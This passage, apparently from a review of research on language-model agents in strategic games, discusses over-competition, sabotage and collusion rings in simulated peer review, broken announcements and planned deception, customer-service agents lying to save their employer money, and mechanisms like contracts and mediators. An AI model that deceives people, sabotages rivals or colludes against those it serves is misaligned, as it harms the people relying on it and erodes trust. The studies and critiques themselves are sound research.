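| | Factual support | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| Persuasive essays | Over-competition | 0.27 | 1.18 | 0.71 |
| | Factual support | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.36 |

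The survival prompt raised over-competition more than fourfold on the open-ended tasks. Most of the increase was in puffery and aggressiveness, with puffery reaching 2.62 out of 4 in the research proposals. Incendiary tone rose mainly in the essays, while sycophancy stayed low. On factual questions, where there is less room for salesmanship, over-competition rose but stayed close to zero.

Ma and colleagues present most of the differences between models in charts and prose. Gemini and Grok exaggerated most, and Claude used the most incendiary language. After six more models were added, Gemini was the most competitive of the ten overall and ChatGPT-4o the least. GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Kimi K2 were also fairly restrained. The ten-model groups had somewhat lower over-competition scores than the groups of four, but they contained different models, so group size may not be the reason.

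The experiment doesn't establish that the models competed more than the rules rewarded, although the term "over-competition" suggests they did. If an evaluator will adopt only one proposal, praising your own and criticising the others may be a sensible way to win. The survival prompt also combined a single prize with a threat of removal, and either could have caused the change. Offering the prize without the threat, or threatening to remove the whole group if it failed, would help separate the two effects.

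It is also unclear whether competitive behaviour caused the drop in accuracy from 24% to 20%. When a fair judge was added to score every proposal and give advice after each round, over-competition on factual questions fell almost to the control level, but accuracy fell further, to 10%. Ma and colleagues suggest that the judge made the debaters converge and discouraged the speculative guesses that hard search questions need. On the open-ended tasks, the judge reduced over-competition and improved factual support, though not to the level of an ordinary debate.

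A biased judge, who praised a favourite whatever it wrote, made several models more sycophantic. It also reduced aggressiveness and incendiary tone, but o3 and Grok exaggerated slightly more. When the debaters themselves voted out the worst proposal, over-competition fell about as much as with the fair judge. But the voting itself became more competitive over the rounds. On the same 0-to-4 scale, expressions of wanting to win rose from 0.05 in the first round of the essay debates to 0.80 in the third, and voting against someone to protect oneself rose from 0.08 to 0.42.

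### Giving up points to stay ahead

In the study by Ramamoorthy and colleagues, where GPT-5-mini gave up a point to avoid finishing behind its peer, models had to give up points to get ahead. The researchers paired eight models in all 56 ordered combinations and gave each pair three payoff matrices. The model first picked an option, then learned whether it was leading or lagging and by how much, and finally saw an option that the peer had supposedly chosen. It could change its choice after each message. Four possible status messages and four possible peer choices made 16 versions for each pair, or 896 conversations per matrix.

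The table shows the points for the model and its peer, with the model's lead in brackets.

| Option | "Constant gap" | "Increasing gap" | "Decreasing gap" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 7 (−2) | 5, 7 (−2) | 5, 9 (−4) |
| B | 4, 2 (+2) | 4, 1 (+3) | 4, 1 (+3) |
| C | 1, −1 (+2) | 2, −2 (+4) | 1, −2 (+3) |
| D | −3, −5 (+2) | −1, −6 (+5) | −3, −4 (+1) |

The names describe the matrices poorly. In the first, the gap is constant only from B to D. Ramamoorthy and colleagues say that earning more points in the second also widens the lead, but it narrows it. In all three matrices, both the model and its peer get the most points from A, so a selfish player and an altruistic one would both choose it. Options B, C and D make sense only for a player that wants to get ahead of the other or hold it back.

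Llama 4 Maverick competed most aggressively, switching to options that took many points from its peer but also considerably reduced its own score. In one conversation, Qwen3 30B switched from A to C after an aggressive move by its peer. The switch gave Qwen3 30B 4 fewer points and its peer 8 fewer. GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash adapted their choices to the situation, while Grok-3-mini mostly pursued its own points.

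Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 chose B throughout the first two matrices. Mistral Small 3.2 also usually chose B, and Ramamoorthy and colleagues describe it as consistently cooperative. But in the first matrix, B gives the model 1 point less than A does, and its peer 5 points less. Claude called B positive-sum, since both sides gain something, and also mentioned that B gave it a modest advantage. If both players' choices count, as the last turn implies, two models that choose B get 6 points each instead of the 12 each they would have got by choosing A.

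Each choice received three scores between 0 and 1, which measure how many points the model gave up out of those available to it, how large a lead it took, and how many points it denied the peer. Ramamoorthy and colleagues describe the first score as self-interest, although a purely self-interested player would always choose A and score 0 on it.

A score above 0 shows that a model passed up points, which ordinary self-interest doesn't explain, but it can't show that the model did so out of rivalry. The first and third scores always rise together from A to D, so a careless model looks like a spiteful one. In the first matrix, a model choosing at random would average 0.41 for points given up and 0.52 for points denied to the peer, while Claude, which always chose B, scored only 0.13 and 0.42. In later turns, a model that has just seen a hostile move may also be retaliating. Options that all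 gave the model the same points but gave the peer different amounts would test for rivalry better, particularly without the competitive "100-point evaluation" in the prompt.

The questionnaires add little. On one, models rated how well statements about envy described them, such as one about being tormented when a rival model makes a better impression on users, and their average ratings were between 4.7 and 6.7 out of 7. But a model can give an indignant answer to such a statement without tending to act on it. Gemini 2.0 Flash called it infuriating to be less intelligent than a peer, yet gave the most modest answers when another questionnaire asked it to compare itself with a "sibling" model. Ramamoorthy and colleagues also report that Llama's ratings of threats at work matched the human pattern best, but the correlation they give is −0.68, so Llama's pattern was close to the reverse.

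Ma and colleagues' questionnaire, which asked debaters how they felt about losing, gave no more consistent results. After the four-model debates, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Grok 4 always accepted their punishment. After the ten-model debates, they accepted it at most 8% of the time and otherwise named someone they said deserved it more. Having more rivals to blame might explain part of the change, but hardly all of it. As in the comparison of questionnaires and games by Abels and colleagues, models' stated preferences are a poor substitute for choices that require them to give something up.

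### Sabotage in simulated peer review

Scientific conferences that accept a fixed share of papers also reward rank, and they let competitors judge one another. *When Reviews Gate Access* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulated a conference that accepted the 27% of papers with the highest average scores. Fifty language-model agents wrote and reviewed papers over ten rounds. In some conditions, a reviewer could sabotage a rival's paper by scoring it two levels too low. In others, ten agents belonged to two rings of five and could give their allies' papers the top score. A third set of conditions allowed both. An audit caught 1% of dishonest reviews and barred each reviewer it caught from submitting papers for two rounds.

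Li and colleagues also varied how many papers an agent could submit. Under the fixed rule, every agent could submit three per round. Under the other rule, the limit depended on an agent's past scores, so giving a rival a low score could also reduce how many papers that rival could submit later. The table shows how often reviewers sabotaged a paper when they had the chance, in the condition that allowed both kinds of dishonesty.

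| Model and goal of ring members | Submission limit | Ring members | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, whole ring's papers | Fixed | 75% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, whole ring's papers | Depends on past scores | 80% | 20% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, own papers only | Fixed | 39% | 12% |
| Qwen3.7-Flash, whole ring's papers | Fixed | 30% | 13% |
| Qwen3.7-Flash, whole ring's papers | Depends on past scores | 32% | 11% |
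| Qwen3.7-Flash, own papers only | Fixed | 26% | 15% |

Agents outside the rings sabotaged about as often as they did when there were no rings, so ring membership explains the difference. Incentives explain part of this effect. Knocking a rival's paper out of the accepted group frees one place, but the saboteur can't choose who gets it. Suppose 40 rejected papers are equally likely to take that place. A reviewer with one paper among them gains a 1 in 40 chance of acceptance. If that reviewer belongs to a ring of five with one such paper each, and counts any member's acceptance as a gain, the chance rises to 5 in 40, while the risk of an audit stays the same.

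To remove this incentive, Li and colleagues told ring members to count only their own papers. The gap in sabotage rates between members and other reviewers shrank, but 44% of it remained for DeepSeek and 71% for Qwen. A numerical agent with the same goal, which calculates the expected number of acceptances and picks the best option, showed no such gap. Its ring members sabotaged 14% of the time and its other reviewers 17%.

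Li and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to in-group bias, but reciprocity could also explain it. Even when only their own papers counted, ring members in both model families gave allies the top score about 95% of the time. Those scores didn't directly help their own papers, but they may have expected their allies to return the favour. The numerical agent's calculation includes how a review affects its own acceptances and future submission limit, but apparently not whether allies will reciprocate, so comparing the models with it can't rule out reciprocity.

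The models also responded to the submission rule differently from the numerical agent. Without rings, making the submission limit depend on past scores raised the numerical agent's sabotage rate from 10% to 61%. DeepSeek's rose from 12% to 20%, and Qwen's fell from 14% to 10%. The conference accepted the same share of papers in every condition, so Li and colleagues didn't test whether agents would sabotage less if it accepted every paper above a fixed standard.

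### When rivalry between teams raises cooperation

Ring members helped one another while sabotaging everyone else. In *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (Tonini and Galke, 2025), the same combination of loyalty and rivalry raised the overall cooperation rate. The study builds on a theory that people reliably sustain cooperation when repeated interaction is combined with competition between groups, but not with either alone.

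Tonini and Galke ran repeated prisoner's dilemma tournaments with three small open models, using six copies of one model in each tournament. In the first condition, all six copies played one another and aimed for the highest personal score. In the second, two teams of three played only against each other and aimed for the highest team score. In the third, copies played both teammates and rivals and aimed for the highest personal and team scores. The table gives cooperation rates over five tournaments per condition.

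| Model | Individuals | Teams, rivals only | Teams, teammates and rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 22% | 23% | 32% |
| Phi-4 reasoning | 21% | 13% | 43% |
| Cogito 14B | 50% | 59% | 55% |

Qwen3 and Phi-4 became more cooperative when they played teammates as well as rivals, but not under rivalry alone. Most of the increase came from the matches between teammates. Cogito followed a different pattern, but it also did worst when Tonini and Galke tested the models' understanding of the game.

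Matches between teammates could account for Phi-4's higher cooperation rate in the third condition. Teammates who care about the team's score have no reason to defect in the prisoner's dilemma, because mutual cooperation gives the team 6 points, one-sided defection 5 and mutual defection 2. Six of the 15 matches in that condition were between teammates. If Phi-4 had always cooperated in those and had cooperated with rivals as rarely as in the second condition, its overall rate would have been about 48%, assuming matches of equal length. Its actual rate was slightly lower, so the result is no evidence that rivalry made Phi-4 cooperate more with the other team.

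It is unclear whether rivalry helped even within teams, because no condition gave players a team score without a rival team to beat. The first condition also rewarded rank, since its goal was the *highest* personal score instead of as many points as possible. The comparison may therefore show that sharing a goal with two teammates produces more cooperation than competing against all five other players.

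Tonini and Galke emphasize first moves, which players made before learning who their opponent was. In the third condition, Qwen3 cooperated on 39% of these moves and Phi-4 on 43%, up from 27% and 29% among individuals. But two of each player's five opponents in that condition were teammates, so a player had a 40% chance of facing one. This gave a player trying to help its team win a reason to cooperate on first moves, which players in the other two conditions lacked.

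## Messages and lies when interests partly conflict

Agents can often talk before they act. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) explains that economists call this cheap talk if sending a message doesn't itself lower the sender's payoff or commit the sender to anything. A selfish player has no reason to mislead anyone in a common-interest game and no reason to say anything useful in a zero-sum game, where its opponent should ignore it. In a mixed-motive game, honesty should depend on how far the players' interests diverge.

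### How much a biased adviser can credibly say

In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out this dependence for a simple case. Suppose a mechanic knows how much work your car needs, on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. The mechanic (the sender) tells you something, and you (the receiver) decide how much work to buy. You want to buy exactly what the car needs, and the mechanic wants you to buy *b* more than that. If the need is ω and you buy *a*, the payoffs are

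$$\text{you: } -(a-\omega)^2 \qquad \text{mechanic: } -(a-\omega-b)^2$$

Exact figures can't be credible here, because if you believed them, the mechanic would report ω + *b*. If you learned to subtract *b*, the mechanic would add 2*b*, and so on.

Rough statements can be credible. Suppose *b* is 0.1 and the mechanic says only "minor" (a need below 0.3) or "major" (above it). You respond by buying the midpoint of that range, 0.15 or 0.65. If the car needs 0.25, the mechanic would like to sell you 0.35, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so the mechanic does better by truthfully saying "minor". At a need of exactly 0.3, the mechanic wants to sell 0.4, which is halfway between your two responses, so both messages are equally good for the mechanic.

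The sender has to be indifferent in this way at every boundary between messages, which makes each interval 4*b* longer than the one below it. If the shortest interval has length ℓ, *N* intervals fill the scale when Nℓ + 2N(N − 1)b = 1. Since ℓ must be positive, the number of informative messages is the largest *N* for which

$$2N(N-1)b < 1$$

- For *b* = 0.05, the left side is 0.6 with three messages and 1.2 with four, so the limit is three. The intervals have lengths of about 0.13, 0.33 and 0.53.
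- For *b* = 0.1, it is 0.4 with two messages and 1.2 with three, so the limit is two.

Once *b* reaches 0.25, no message can be informative. Harmony at that point is still about +0.69, if we weight every combination of need and purchase equally, so a fairly small conflict is enough to make talk between selfish players useless. The formula gives only an upper limit, because there is always an equilibrium in which the sender babbles and the receiver ignores it.

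People usually reveal more than this theory predicts, perhaps because they dislike lying. *Truth and Deception* (2026) adds a cost of lying to the theory and finds that a higher cost makes the sender lie less. Receivers can also be too trusting, even when they know the sender's incentives, as *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (2026) notes.

In *Information and Contract Design for Repeated Interactions between Agents with Misaligned Incentives* (2026), one program that learned only from its rewards advised another that wanted to collect apples. The more the adviser preferred diamonds, the less often its advice helped the receiver.

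### Do language models become vaguer as the conflict grows?

Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, put language models in the mechanic's position. They gave each model the true value and the bias *b*, and asked for one short message to the receiver. The planned experiment covered four models, five levels of *b*, three framings and 200 true values, or 12,000 calls. One framing was neutral, one told the model to maximise its own payoff, and one told it that accurate and honest communication was important. The researchers later added four reasoning models and more prompts.

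They divided the scale into 20 equal slices and measured how much a message revealed about which slice contained the true value. A score of 1 means the message identified the slice exactly, and 0 means it revealed nothing. The table averages the scores across the three framings and seven of the eight models. It leaves out Llama 3.3 70B, which broke the required format in 16% of its messages.

| Bias *b* | Most messages in equilibrium | Informativeness in that equilibrium | Informativeness of the models' messages |
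|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No limit | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The messages became less informative as *b* rose, but by much less than the theory predicts. Telling models to maximise their own payoff rather than to be honest made almost no difference.

The models mostly reported the true value plus *b*. At *b* = 0.01, 99.5% of reports across the three framings were within 0.002 of that sum, so models exaggerated even when instructed to be honest. Whether this counts as honest depends on the receiver, because one who knows *b* can subtract it to recover the truth, while one who takes the number at face value will do exactly what the sender wants. The prompts didn't specify which kind of receiver the model faced.

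The experiment also gave the models no reason to be vague. Hasani Balyani and colleagues calculated payoffs with a statistical receiver that they fitted to each model's messages afterwards, and this receiver corrects for any consistent exaggeration. Against it, a sender with *b* = 0.12 loses 0.014 on average by revealing everything and 0.050 by playing the equilibrium. The researchers acknowledge that the results don't show what models would do where vagueness earns a higher payoff.

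Some of the models could have played the equilibrium. When the prompt included the number of intervals in the equilibrium, Gemini 3.5 Flash stated a correct interval in 84–99% of its messages and GPT-5.5 in 65–80%. Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3 did so less often, and the four non-reasoning models never did. The boundary formula is standard, so the reasoning models may have recalled it instead of deriving it.

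### Broken announcements in six repeated games

In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied agents' announcements about what they would do next. Groups of five agents played six games for ten rounds, with 20 runs per condition. In each round, every agent first wrote a private plan naming its intended action. The agents then took turns making public announcements, read all of them, and privately chose their actions.

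An agent broke its announcement if it took a different action from the one it had announced. Shi and colleagues classed a broken announcement as planned deception if the agent's private plan had already differed from the announcement, and as a change of mind if the plan had matched it. The table gives the percentage of announcements that agents broke when all five were copies of one model, with the figure for the first round alone in brackets.

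| Game | What the players face | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's dilemma | They split the bill, so others help pay for an expensive dish | 97 (90) | 27 (100) | 98 (96) |
| Public goods | They share a pot that grows, but giving loses the giver money | 26 (97) | 20 (100) | 88 (89) |
| Shared lake | They get nothing if the total catch is too high | 74 (86) | 54 (95) | 10 (31) |
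| Volunteer's dilemma | One must give up 1 point, or everyone loses 5 | 29 (10) | 62 (60) | 66 (98) |
| Crowded bar | Going pays only if fewer than half go | 49 (46) | 37 (39) | 99 (100) |
| Weakest link | The lowest effort determines everyone's reward | 15 (57) | 0 (0) | 25 (72) |

In the diner's, public goods and lake games, an agent gains if it persuades the others to cooperate but doesn't cooperate itself. In the volunteer and bar games, an agent can often do better by truthfully announcing that it will make the selfish choice. For example, if the others believe that it won't volunteer, one of them has a reason to. In the weakest-link game, everyone does best if all make the maximum effort, so an agent gains nothing by misleading the others.

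In the first round, GPT and Claude followed these incentives fairly closely, but Llama did not. GPT and Claude broke 86–100% of their announcements in the diner's, public goods and lake games, and at most 60% in the others. Over all ten rounds, differences between the games account for 35% of the variation in the table and differences between the models for 16%. The remaining 49% comes from how particular models respond to particular games, so neither the conflict of interest nor a model's general honesty is a good predictor by itself.

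Some of Llama's broken announcements helped the other players or helped nobody. In the diner's game, its agents announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one. They averaged 2.99 points each, compared with 2.00 for GPT's agents, which announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one. In the bar game, Llama's agents announced that they would go, but nearly all stayed at home and earned zero.

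Honesty also didn't always mean cooperation. In the diner's game, Claude ordered the expensive dish almost every time in both rounds. It broke every announcement in the first round but only 6% in the second, because it had started to announce its defection. In the public goods game, GPT became honest as its contributions fell to almost nothing. Claude also became more honest there, but its payoff rose from 5.00 to 6.07, out of 7.50 for full cooperation.

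Shi and colleagues also tested groups that mixed models. In the diner's game, one Llama agent among four Claude agents earned 0.02 per round, while the Claude agents earned 2.62 each. They think that Llama treats announcements as commitments, while GPT and Claude treat them as cheap talk. Their measurements only partly support this. Llama's actions matched the Claude agents' announcements 55% of the time, but the Claude agents' actions matched Llama's announcements 80% of the time. When two Llama agents joined three GPT agents, the Llama agents earned more than the GPT agents (4.38 against 1.53).

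A companion study, *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), tested nine models in single rounds of the same games. The researchers assigned the announcements, and the models broke 57% of them. Models broke their announcements 73% of the time when they could gain by it without hurting the group, and 38% of the time when they could gain only at the group's expense. This suggests some restraint, but the two kinds of opportunity mostly arose in different games.

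The 57% is weak evidence of dishonesty. The models hadn't chosen to promise anything, and some of the assigned announcements would have been foolish to keep. A model that ignored its announcements and chose actions at random would have broken 50% of them in games with two actions and 83% in games with six. In most cases, the models' written reasoning showed little or no awareness that they were breaking a promise.

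### Declared attacks in a sustainability game

In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026), agents declared their intentions in a longer and more hostile game. Twenty copies of GPT-5-mini built up industry and armies for up to 40 turns, and each could attack one neighbour per turn. Industry and armies used up a shared biosphere, and everyone lost if it ran out. The researchers falsely told the agents that they could restore the biosphere.

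In some runs, each agent told its neighbours whom it would attack in the next turn, if anyone. Bhandary and colleagues compared about 18,700 of these declarations with what the agents then did, and sorted the mismatches into three types:

- A **bluff** is a declared attack that doesn't happen.
- A **diversion** is an attack on a different target from the declared one.
- A **backstab** is an attack after a declaration of peace.

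Agents didn't follow through on 44% of their declarations when the prompt didn't mention lying, and on 65% when it explicitly allowed lying. Most of the increase came from diversions, which doubled from 17% to 34% of declarations. Backstabs made up only 0.4–2% of all declarations, but that share would also be low if agents seldom declared peace.

The 44% is probably an overestimate of how often agents lied. A turn passed between a declaration and the action, and the agent may have changed its mind because the target had built up its army or been eliminated. The agents recorded no private plan, so we can't separate these changes of mind from deception. But changes of mind should have been about as common with permission to lie as without it, so the 21-point increase with permission is better evidence of deliberate lying.

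Mismatch rates were similar at all three starting levels of the biosphere, so there is no sign that agents lied more when there was less to share. Showing agents how truthful their neighbours had been barely changed the overall rate, but it made backstabs rarer.

Despite the lies, declarations seem to have helped the group. The biosphere ran out in 7% of runs with declarations and 40% of runs without them. But with declarations, the share of agents that survived fell from 65% to 35%, and attacks became slightly more frequent.

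### Telling a lie from a mistake or a changed plan

A false statement is a lie only if the speaker knows it is false. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) checks for this knowledge before scoring any deception. In its 112 cases, a model plays a customer-service agent whose employer would save money by denying a request. In one case, the customer is entitled to a refund to their card, but the company would prefer to keep the money.

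The model first answers a question about what the customer is owed, with no customer present and no mention of the company's interest. Only cases that it answers correctly count. The same model then talks to a simulated customer under one of three prompts. The first gives it a business incentive but doesn't mention lying, the second tells it to lie, and the third gives it no conflicting incentive. The third prompt shows how often the model makes false claims by accident.

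Some of the 18 models rarely made false claims under the incentive alone, while others made them in several types of business. An explicit instruction to lie substantially raised the rate for most of the models.

A neutral question can show whether an agent knows a fact, but an agent can sincerely announce a future action and then not take it. *When Agents Lie* uses agents' private plans to address this problem. By the study's definition, agents had planned to break about 79% of the announcements that they broke. They changed their minds in at most 3% of decisions in three of the games, but in 14–24% in the volunteer, lake and bar games, probably because the best action in those games often depends on what the others have just announced.

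The plans are only text that the model wrote, and they may not reflect what determines its choice. The planning prompt also asked separately what the agent would do and what it would say, which may have suggested that the answers could differ. That wording can't have been enough to produce lies by itself, since Claude never broke an announcement in the weakest-link game under the same prompt. That game is a useful control because an agent gains nothing by deceiving others in it. Llama still broke 25% of its announcements there, so some of its broken announcements in the other games were probably not attempts to gain an advantage either.

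## Agreements that change the payoffs: shared rewards, contracts and mediators

A promise leaves the payoff matrix unchanged, so a selfish player keeps it only when doing so earns more points. An agreement to transfer points between players changes the matrix and can make cooperation the selfish choice. In the group experiments, the bonus for sharing information changed the payoffs by adding outside money, and the sanctions changed them by destroying points. Players can also change the payoffs without adding money or destroying points, by redistributing what the game already gives them.

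### Reward exchange and the self-interest level

Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) study a simple agreement that they call reward exchange. Each of *n* players keeps a share *s* of its payoff and divides the rest equally among the others. If player *i* earns $r_i$ in the game, it ends up with

$$r_i' = s\,r_i + \frac{1-s}{n-1}\sum_{j \ne i} r_j$$

In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, defecting against a cooperator gains you 2 points and loses the other player 3. Under reward exchange, you keep a share *s* of your gain and bear 1 − *s* of their loss, so cooperating is at least as good when 3(1 − *s*) ≥ 2*s*, or *s* ≤ 0.6. Against a defector, defecting gains you 1 point and loses the other player 4, so cooperating is at least as good when *s* ≤ 0.8. Cooperation is therefore dominant for *s* up to 0.6, although at exactly 0.6 it ties with defection against a cooperator.

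This largest share is the game's self-interest level. At *s* = 0.6, the other player's payoff counts two thirds as much as your own (0.4/0.6). This is the same threshold as for a player who cares about others with weight w = 2/3, but here neither player has to care about the other, because each owns part of the other's payoff.

In the linear public goods game with multiplier *k*, contributing one more unit changes your own payoff by *k*/*n* − 1 and raises everyone else's by *k*/*n*. After the exchange, your payoff changes by

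$$s\left(\frac{k}{n}-1\right) + (1-s)\frac{k}{n} = \frac{k}{n} - s$$

A player gains by contributing as long as *s*, the share of their own payoff they keep, is below *k*/*n*, the multiplier divided by the number of players. The self-interest level therefore equals the marginal per capita return. With a multiplier of 1.6, it is 0.4 for four players and 0.2 for eight, so eight players would each have to give away 80% of their payoff.

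When players affect only some of the others, equal sharing can make them give away more of their payoffs than cooperation requires. Willis and colleagues describe a three-player dilemma in which defecting earns a player 1 point and cooperating gives 3 points to the next player in a circle. If everyone shares equally with both others, each can keep at most 60% of their own payoff. If each player shares only with the one whose cooperation benefits them, each can keep up to 75%.

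### The selfishness level

Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, ask a similar question with a weaker requirement. They add a fraction α of the total payoff to each player's own payoff, and define the selfishness level as the smallest α at which some outcome with the highest total is a Nash equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation is then worth 3 + 6α to each player, and defecting against a cooperator is worth 5 + 5α. These are equal at α = 2, so the selfishness level is 2. In general, the level depends on a player's gain from leaving the best outcome divided by the resulting fall in the total.

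| Game | Self-interest level | Selfishness level |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.6 | 2 |
| Stag hunt | 0.67 | 0 |
| Chicken | 0.5 | 0 |
| Public goods, 4 players, multiplier 1.6 | 0.4 | 1 |

A higher self-interest level means cooperation is easier to achieve, while a higher selfishness level means it is harder. For the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, the two measures describe the same amount of sharing. They differ in the stag hunt. Hunting stag together is already an equilibrium, so Apt and Schäfer's measure requires no sharing. Willis and colleagues require cooperation to be dominant, so that it is the best choice even for players who don't trust their partner.

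Both measures rank games differently from harmony. Chicken has a higher harmony than the prisoner's dilemma (−0.08 against −0.69) but a lower self-interest level. In this version of chicken, if the other driver swerves, you gain 2 points and they lose 2 when you drive straight instead of swerving. The total stays the same, so the temptation to drive straight disappears only if the players split their rewards equally.

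The selfishness level is infinite for a market in which firms choose quantities. In the two-firm market described earlier, each firm produces 3.75 units at the joint optimum. If one firm produces 3.85 instead, its profit rises by 0.365 while the firms' total falls by only 0.01. Each time the extra output is halved, the ratio of gain to loss roughly doubles, so no finite α removes the incentive to produce more. Reward exchange still works if each firm passes on exactly half its profit, since both then want the highest total.

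### Tests with learning agents

These levels are easy to calculate from a payoff matrix, but not for games with thousands of steps. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, estimated them by experiment with reinforcement-learning agents, programs that learn by trial and error from their rewards. They first trained the agents to maximise their own rewards, which made the test demanding because the agents started with selfish habits. They then lowered *s* in stages until the group did about as well as it ever would.

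In Commons Harvest, agents pick apples that regrow more slowly as a patch empties and never regrow once it is bare. Groups of two to four agents preserved the patches without sharing rewards, but larger groups stripped them. With seven agents, the average harvest was 208 apples at *s* = 0.46, 295 at 0.33 and 540 at 0.29, so the self-interest level is between 0.29 and 0.33.

In Clean Up, apples grow only if somebody cleans a river. The estimate was between 0.25 and 0.29, and the improvement was more gradual. In one recorded group, an agent became a full-time cleaner whose only reward was its share of the others' harvest.

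Sharing rewards didn't help in the third game, Externality Mushrooms, where five agents choose between mushrooms that reward only the eater and mushrooms that reward everyone. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same kind grow, so the shared ones were the better choice even for a selfish agent. Agents trained in the full group from the start didn't learn this. Their failure to learn produced selfish play that looked like the result of a social dilemma, but transferring rewards would not be expected to fix it.

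### A contract on the same matrix

Reward exchange transfers points whatever the players do, but a contract can make a transfer depend on particular actions. Suppose that in the prisoner's dilemma, a player who defects against a cooperator must give the cooperator *t* points. The table shows your payoffs for several values of *t*.

| t | Both cooperate | Only you cooperate | Only you defect | Both defect | Harmony | Best reply |
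|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 | −0.69 | Defect |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 | −0.33 | Defect against a cooperator; tie against a defector |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | +0.64 | Tie against a cooperator; cooperate against a defector |
| 2.5 | 3 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1 | +1 | Cooperate |
| 5 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 1 | −0.69 | Cooperate |

Against a defector, cooperating is better once the payment *t* exceeds 1. Against a cooperator, it is better once 5 − *t* falls below 3, which happens when *t* exceeds 2. Cooperation is therefore strictly dominant when *t* exceeds 2. At *t* = 2, the matrix is the same as the one reward exchange produces at *s* = 0.6. At *t* = 2.5, both players get the same payoff in every outcome, so the game is one of common interest. If both players cooperate, neither pays anything.

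Larger payments keep cooperation dominant but make the players' interests conflict again. At *t* = 5, harmony is back to −0.69, because a cooperator now earns most when the other player defects. Two players who understand the contract will both cooperate, but a player who understands it can profit if the other doesn't and defects.

### Delegating to a mediator

A mediator changes the game without any payments. You can let it choose your action, and it follows a published rule based on how many players have delegated. A good rule for the prisoner's dilemma is to cooperate for both players if both delegate, and to defect for a player who delegates alone. Your payoffs are then:

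| | Other delegates | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **You delegate** | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| **You cooperate** | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| **You defect** | 1 | 5 | 1 |

Delegating is never worse than either alternative, and it is better than both if the other player delegates too. This depends on the mediator not cooperating for a lone delegator. If it did, a defector could earn 5 points at that player's expense.

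### CoopEval: four ways to sustain cooperation

In CoopEval, Tewolde and colleagues compared contracts and mediators with the repeated games described earlier. Their six models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points and matched it with every combination of models three times, for more than 50,000 decisions in total. The games were:

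- a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0;
- a traveller's dilemma, in which two sellers name prices from 2 to 5, and both receive the lower price, plus 2 points for the seller who named it and minus 2 for the other;
- a trust game, in which the first player decides whether to invest 4 more points with the second, whose business quadruples them, and the second decides whether to share the returns;
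- a three-player public goods game with a multiplier of 1.5.

Every player proposed a design for the mediator or contract and voted on all the proposals. A contract listed a payment for each action and took effect only if all players signed it.

The scores below run from 0, the payoff when everyone defects, to 1, the payoff when everyone cooperates. The scores for single games are their average payoffs, rescaled in the same way as the overall scores.

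| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Public goods | Average | After successful models spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Repetition, same partners | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.33 | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Changing partners, with their records | 0.41 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.321 | – |
| Changing partners, with fuller records | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.227 | – |
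| Mediator | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.47 | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contract | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.801 | 0.999 |

Without a mechanism, only GPT-4o cooperated much, about half the time in most of the games. The other models defected whether or not they reasoned before answering.

Contracts had the highest average mainly because of the public goods game, where they scored 0.88 and no other mechanism reached 0.5. In the trust game, plain repetition did best. The averages cover only four games, so adding others could easily change the ranking, particularly the order of mediators and repetition.

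When partners changed, cooperation was lower from the first round. All but the two Gemini models free-rode or undercut their partners in 50–100% of first moves in the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma. In later rounds, the models cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no history. They defected 80–100% of the time against partners that had just defected.

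The last column comes from a simulation of users switching to more successful models. It starts with equal numbers of each model and increases the share of those that earn more. Without a mechanism, the few cooperators disappear. With repetition, mediators or contracts, the simulation ends in almost full cooperation. The models learned nothing during the simulation, which reuses payoffs from matches already played. The rise in cooperation shows that some models cooperated almost perfectly with one another and out-earned the rest. Tewolde and colleagues didn't run the simulation for changing partners, where they couldn't assign a payoff to each combination of models.

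### Do models understand what they sign?

Most of the contracts that models proposed would have made cooperation at least weakly dominant, including 94% in the public goods game and 81% in the prisoner's dilemma. In the trust game, only Claude proposed such contracts more than two thirds of the time. This may be partly because the trust game requires a larger payment. The second player gives up 10 points by sharing, whereas a player gives up only 1 by cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma, so a contract with a small payment fails in the trust game.

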